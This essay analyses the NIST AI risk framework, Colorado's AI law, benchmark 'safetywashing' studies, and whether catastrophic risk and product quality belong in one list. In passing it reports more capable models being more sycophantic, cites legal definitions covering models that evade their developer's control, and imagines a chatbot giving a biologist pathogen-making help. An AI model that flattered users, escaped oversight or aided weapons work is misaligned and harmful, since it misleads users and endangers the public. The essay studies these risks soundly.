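### Colorado's defence for firms that followed NIST

Colorado gave the NIST framework a more direct legal role. Under the state's 2024 AI law, organisations that used AI for consequential decisions about consumers had to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could show this by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with the framework. Dhiman adds that the framework could also support an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for how organisations manage AI, could support the same defence.

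A legal defence of this kind needs a standard that a firm can fail, but the framework sets no thresholds. The bank could record that it wrongly refuses 20 per cent of good payers in group X and 5 per cent in group Y, explain why it preferred that to the alternatives, and have a programme consistent with the framework. Its programme could also be consistent if it chose one of the alternatives and explained why. The defence would still have had some value, because a bank that had never compared its error rates by group would have struggled to use it.

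Colorado has since abandoned the approach. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It also drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination.

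In their place, organisations owe people disclosure, explanation, correction and a chance to request human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). These duties would help the plumber whose repayment record the bank's model mixed up with her sister's, since she could find out why the bank refused her and have the record corrected. They would do less for a good payer in group X, because her record may be accurate and the disparity shows only when someone compares the two groups. She would have to rely on existing discrimination law, which still applies.

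### The American revision and the word "fair"

The framework is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) now has a notice of this instruction above the original text. According to the notice, a revised version is in progress, but none appears to have been published. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, updated on 30 September 2026, mentioned a webinar and a consultation on evaluation methods, but no revised framework.

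The instruction does not mention fairness or bias. Deleting only the subjects it names would barely change the chapter on trustworthiness and could leave all seven characteristics in place. The words "misinformation" and "climate" do not appear in that chapter. "Diversity" appears once, in advice to seek a wide range of views, and "equity" appears once, where NIST says what fairness includes.

A broader one might treat the whole characteristic as a matter of diversity, equity and inclusion. Dropping it would be awkward, because Congress named both fairness and bias when it told NIST to define the aspects of trustworthiness, and a White House plan cannot amend a statute. Keeping "fair" but narrowing its meaning to statistical error or already illegal discrimination would be easier. That could lead NIST to remove its discussion of systemic bias, including its warning that a system with balanced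 predictions may still worsen existing disparities. The framework might then no longer prompt the bank to ask why applicants from some neighbourhoods have thin credit histories.

Two American documents from 2026 give slight hints about how the characteristics are weighed. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline NIST's planned guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. They promise to address the characteristics as the existing framework defines them, which would include fairness. Yet their examples and priorities concern matters such as predictable behaviour, resistance to attack and safe failure, and they never mention fairness, bias or privacy. That may reflect the subject, since fairness between groups is seldom the main worry about software that stabilises a power grid.

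There is less reason to leave fairness out of a framework for banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework in 2026 for examining how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. Its table of contents lists headings for privacy, cybersecurity and transparency, but none for fairness. The "Compliance" heading may well cover fair-lending law, so the lack of a separate heading is weak evidence that examiners will neglect fairness.

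Even without the word "fair", the framework would give the bank some reason to compare groups. Under accuracy, NIST suggests breaking down results by segment of the data, which would reveal the 20 and 5 per cent figures. But the framework would no longer prompt the bank to consider whether the difference was acceptable. The framework is voluntary, but Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, so its wording also matters to organisations that didn't choose to adopt it.

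### Whether following the framework reduces harm

None of the works discussed above measures whether organisations that follow the NIST framework cause less harm than those that do not. Dhiman combines the framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 into a single scheme and applies the scheme to two examples, including a credit-scoring system. This shows how a company might organise its compliance work, but Dhiman acknowledges that no long-term field study or controlled experiment has validated the scheme.

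Such a study would be difficult. Careful firms may be the most likely to adopt a voluntary framework, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would credit NIST with care the adopters already took. Researchers could do better by following lenders that adopted the framework at different times and comparing each lender's wrongful refusals and defaults before and after adoption. They would still need to decide what counts as less harm. If a bank adopted the framework and then chose to accept 300 more defaults to avoid wrongly refusing 75 good payers in group X, researchers might disagree about whether harm had fallen.

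## Whether one list should cover both catastrophic risk and product quality

Some critics object that a single list blurs the prevention of catastrophe with product quality, which is how well a product does what its buyers and users need under the conditions of use. The word "trustworthy" covers protection against both an engineered pandemic, which nobody could put right, and a wrongly refused loan, which the bank can put right by apologising to the plumber and lending to her next month.

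### How much of the list is product quality

ISO and IEC have a separate standard for the quality of AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059 (2023). It extends ISO/IEC 25010, the general model that software engineers use to write specifications and acceptance tests. The model covers both the product itself and "quality in use", meaning the results when people use the product. ISO and IEC kept the general headings and added or adapted entries for AI.

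| Heading in ISO/IEC 25059 | Entries for AI | Nearest NIST characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functional correctness, functional adaptability | Valid and reliable |
| Reliability | Robustness | Valid and reliable |
| Security | Intervenability | Secure and resilient; safe |
| Usability | Transparency, user controllability | Accountable and transparent |
| Freedom from risk (in use) | Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Safe; fair, with harmful bias managed |
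| Efficiency, compatibility, maintainability, portability | None | None |

Functional adaptability is a system's ability to learn from data and past actions, while intervenability is an operator's ability to step in before the system does harm.

Product quality models overlap heavily with the trustworthiness lists because some defects, such as failing brakes in a car, make a product both bad and dangerous. ISO and IEC made safety a heading of product quality when they revised their general model in 2023. But a quality model starts from the needs of buyers and users, and some of the people an AI system could harm are neither, such as someone who catches a disease that a stranger designed with a chatbot's help.

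### The case for separate names

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, as saying that people want different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for ensuring that "AIs used by banks make fair loans". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extinction risks, also wanted more precise words. He said that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

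The full argument has three premises:

- Catastrophe and poor quality differ in scale, in who suffers and in the evidence available.
- A single list invites people to trade protection against one for improvement in the other.
- Effort then goes to whatever is easiest to measure and sell.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history behind the objection. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and company trust-and-safety teams were the first to define the problem and had always defined it broadly. She said the UK government tried to narrow the term in 2023, when it set up an institute to study advanced AI.

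The history of the term "AI safety" doesn't clearly support either side. For years a small group used it mainly for catastrophic risk. But around 2015 people in that group seem to have embraced the term partly because it also covered more respectable problems, such as self-driving cars that crash. Some of them later switched to "alignment" or "existential safety" when the broader meaning became dominant.

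Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the older definition used in safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They count both social injustice and extinction as later additions to that definition. They also find that the threshold for harm has fallen, so that safety now includes users' moods and emotional wellbeing. They do not say whether this is progress. Their classification is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky, because mass death from a weapon is a kind of harm the older definition already covers, only on a vast scale. The newer idea is that people might lose control of their future to machines.

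Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad meaning of AI safety, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. This would bring people who study bias and privacy into the same policy discussions as people who study weapons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect this to reduce harm more effectively, because each project would have to compete on what it could achieve.

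That is a reasonable case for one research field, but a broad field can use different tests for different problems. Medicine covers both sprained ankles and heart attacks, and an emergency nurse still sends the heart attack patient in first. Nelson could be right about the word "safety", and Yudkowsky could also be right that the two problems need different treatment.

### What a clean record can show

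A bank can check its loan model against repayments and adjust it every quarter, and the people harmed by the model's errors are mostly loan applicants. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the product, and a developer cannot wait for several attacks to happen before estimating how often they occur.

One argument for a single list is that catastrophic harm and poor product quality are both risks, so one method can handle them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, with no upper limit on severity.

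Two invented products show where this reply works and where it fails. Product A kills 100 people every year. Product B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million, which also comes to 100 expected deaths a year. After ten years, A has killed 1,000 people and regulators have presumably banned it, but there is a 99.99 per cent chance that B has killed nobody and has the same safety record as a harmless product.

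NIST's definition therefore covers the difference in scale, but the difference in evidence is a problem for anyone who relies on past incidents. For B, an assessor would need other evidence, such as tests of whether the product gives an attacker useful help.

Safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that produce comparable scores, rarely weight harms by severity when scoring AI agents, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks. Without such weights, an agent can lose as many points for deleting the wrong file as for helping someone make a poison.

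### Trading safety for quality

If an assessor averages the seven scores, a developer can offset a loss of safety with gains in accuracy, privacy and fairness. A bank might accept that exchange if the lost safety meant a few more unaffordable loans, though it shouldn't do so lightly. But no gain in privacy could make up for a system that helps with biological weapons.

NIST does not let high scores on other characteristics offset catastrophic risk. Where "catastrophic risks are present", it says development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can sufficiently manage the risks.

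NIST's rule is weaker in practice than it sounds. It appears in a passage on setting priorities, several pages before the seven characteristics, so someone who works only from the list will miss it. NIST doesn't define "catastrophic" there, and it declines to say how much risk is tolerable. Where no guidelines exist, it asks organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The developer therefore often decides whether the rule applies, even though it would lose money by stopping.

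The phrase "are present" is ambiguous. Read literally, it could require developers to halt work on any model with some small chance of contributing to a disaster. But a developer could also read it as applying only when a disaster is nearly under way.

### A chatbot that does well on all seven counts

Suppose the bank also offers its customers a general-purpose chatbot, licensed from a large developer. It is accurate, reliable and secure, gives clear explanations of its answers, deletes conversations on request, serves every group equally well, and has never hurt anyone in ordinary use. The developer publishes how it works and takes responsibility for the chatbot's mistakes. But the chatbot can also give a trained biologist enough help with virology to solve the problems that have so far kept her from making a dangerous pathogen.

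Most of the seven characteristics give no obvious reason to withdraw the system, and some of its strengths make the problem worse. Its clear explanations help the biologist, and deleting her conversations leaves investigators with less evidence. Protections against intruders don't stop her, because she has an account.

That leaves safety, which NIST defines in terms of danger "under defined conditions". If the developer defines those conditions as customers asking about money, the chatbot passes. A stricter assessor could fail it by including foreseeable misuse. She could also fail it on resilience, which NIST extends to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)". But an assessor can use the list to identify the danger only if she is already looking for it.

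A more basic difficulty with scoring the two problems together is that greater capability can improve a product while also making it more dangerous. A chatbot that knows more is a better product for the bank. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which assessors might judge worse than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that the older model cannot.

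NIST dealt with weapons more directly in July 2024 in a companion guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile. NIST described twelve risks of generative AI and matched each to characteristics of trustworthy AI. It matched the risk of AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to "Safe" and "Explainable and Interpretable", but not to "Secure and Resilient", which it did use for dangerous, violent or hateful content.

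NIST also applied "Safe" to confabulated answers, leaks of personal data and the carbon emissions from training. At least nine of the twelve risks have this label, so it does little to distinguish weapons risks from environmental ones. The headings separate catastrophic misuse from other risks much better, because NIST gave weapons a heading of their own.

The guide covered only risks with existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. NIST reported research in which language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. But by July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that it would give meaningful help with such attacks. Waiting for evidence is sensible for most product faults, but on biological risk it left NIST about a year behind.

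In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that good scores on listed properties such as fairness, robustness or safety are necessary for responsible design but not enough to show that a system is safe. They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from whole arrangements of people, machines and incentives. At Chernobyl, they write, investigators found no specific component failure to blame, because the disaster came from interactions between parts working as designed.

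The chatbot fits this account because the danger depends on the model, the biologist's training, and perhaps a laboratory supplier that fills her order without asking questions. Each of these could meet its own specification. NIST partly agrees, saying that addressing the characteristics individually will not ensure trustworthiness.

Kroll and colleagues would not side with Yudkowsky, however. They reject the "existential risk" framing because it draws attention away from real systems to hypothetical inventions. Their own examples make this objection hard to accept in full. Engineers warned about the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded, and managers were wrong to discount them. A risk that has not yet materialised can still deserve analysis, provided someone can describe how it would come about.

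### What safety scores measure

Researchers can partly test whether effort goes to what is easily measured and sold. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. If they do not, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and their scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put each benchmark on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weights that best captured how the models differed. Each model *i* then had one capability score:

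$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here *z* is the model's standardised score on benchmark *j*, and *w* is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. The researchers then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are the same, and minus 100 per cent means they are reversed.

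| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes | -37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | -49.9% |
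| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | -66.8% |

The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent, lower than the ETHICS test's correlation with capability. Greater capability did not improve everything, since more capable models were also more sycophantic.

These figures only partly support the objection. Scores on the fairness tests, including one about loans, were among the least correlated with capability. The scores that companies could most easily improve by building a stronger model were those for "alignment" and "truthfulness", terms closer to the concerns of people who fear catastrophe. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

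The models in that study are now old, but a later study found a similar problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, either positively or negatively, than with scores on other tests of the same kind. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

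One example is the accuracy score on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. A question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym, then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias score companies report with a new model. They accept that weak agreement among safety tests does not prove the tests are poor, since safety may have several parts.

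One number is also not enough for a buyer assessing an AI agent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, where models review records of what agents did. The AgentHarm score does not separate refusal from incompetence, so a weak model may look safe because it cannot complete the task.

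Another weakness of R-Judge is its headline score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

This evidence shows that companies could present capability as safety, and Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported one such benchmark as a safety measure. None of the three studies tracks how companies spend their money or compares firms that use a single list with firms that use separate ones. Safety scores are easy to misuse, as the premise holds, but the studies do not show that using a single list causes the misuse.

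### How institutions responded

The EU expert group struggled with this question from the start. Its December 2018 draft had a passage on longer-term concerns, which mentioned self-improving artificial general intelligence and noted that members could not agree on the wording. The final guidelines of April 2019 kept a short passage on these concerns but moved the examples to a footnote, which said that many people thought them unrealistic. None of the seven requirements explicitly covers catastrophe.

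Researchers at Berkeley tried to strengthen NIST's framework by proposing additions to it. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) proposed that organisations include factors that could lead to catastrophe in their risk assessments and report them. They also proposed a supplement for general-purpose AI, which a Berkeley team published and updated in January 2025. The supplement follows the structure of NIST's framework but asks developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk in advance and use them when deciding whether to proceed. These thresholds supply some of what NIST's stop rule lacks, although developers still choose them.

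In February 2025, the UK government narrowed the scope of its AI Safety Institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute and saying it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Lawmakers have mostly written separate rules. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and different duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health and safety. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how developers can meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks for them to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The bank would answer for its loan model under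 the high-risk rules, and the chatbot's developer would answer for the weapons risk under the systemic-risk rules. Neither could offset a failure with a good record elsewhere.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks and what thresholds they use. The law is less demanding than NIST's stop rule because it does not require developers to stop when a model crosses a threshold, but it is binding.

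Separate rules for catastrophic risk can also leave gaps. SB 53 applies to general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's systemic-risk duties also apply only to general-purpose models. In its 2024 guide, NIST warned about specialised tools for chemical and biological design, which may offer more help with a pathogen than a chatbot. A small tool of that kind could fall outside both sets of rules. NIST's list is vague, but it applies to AI systems of any size.
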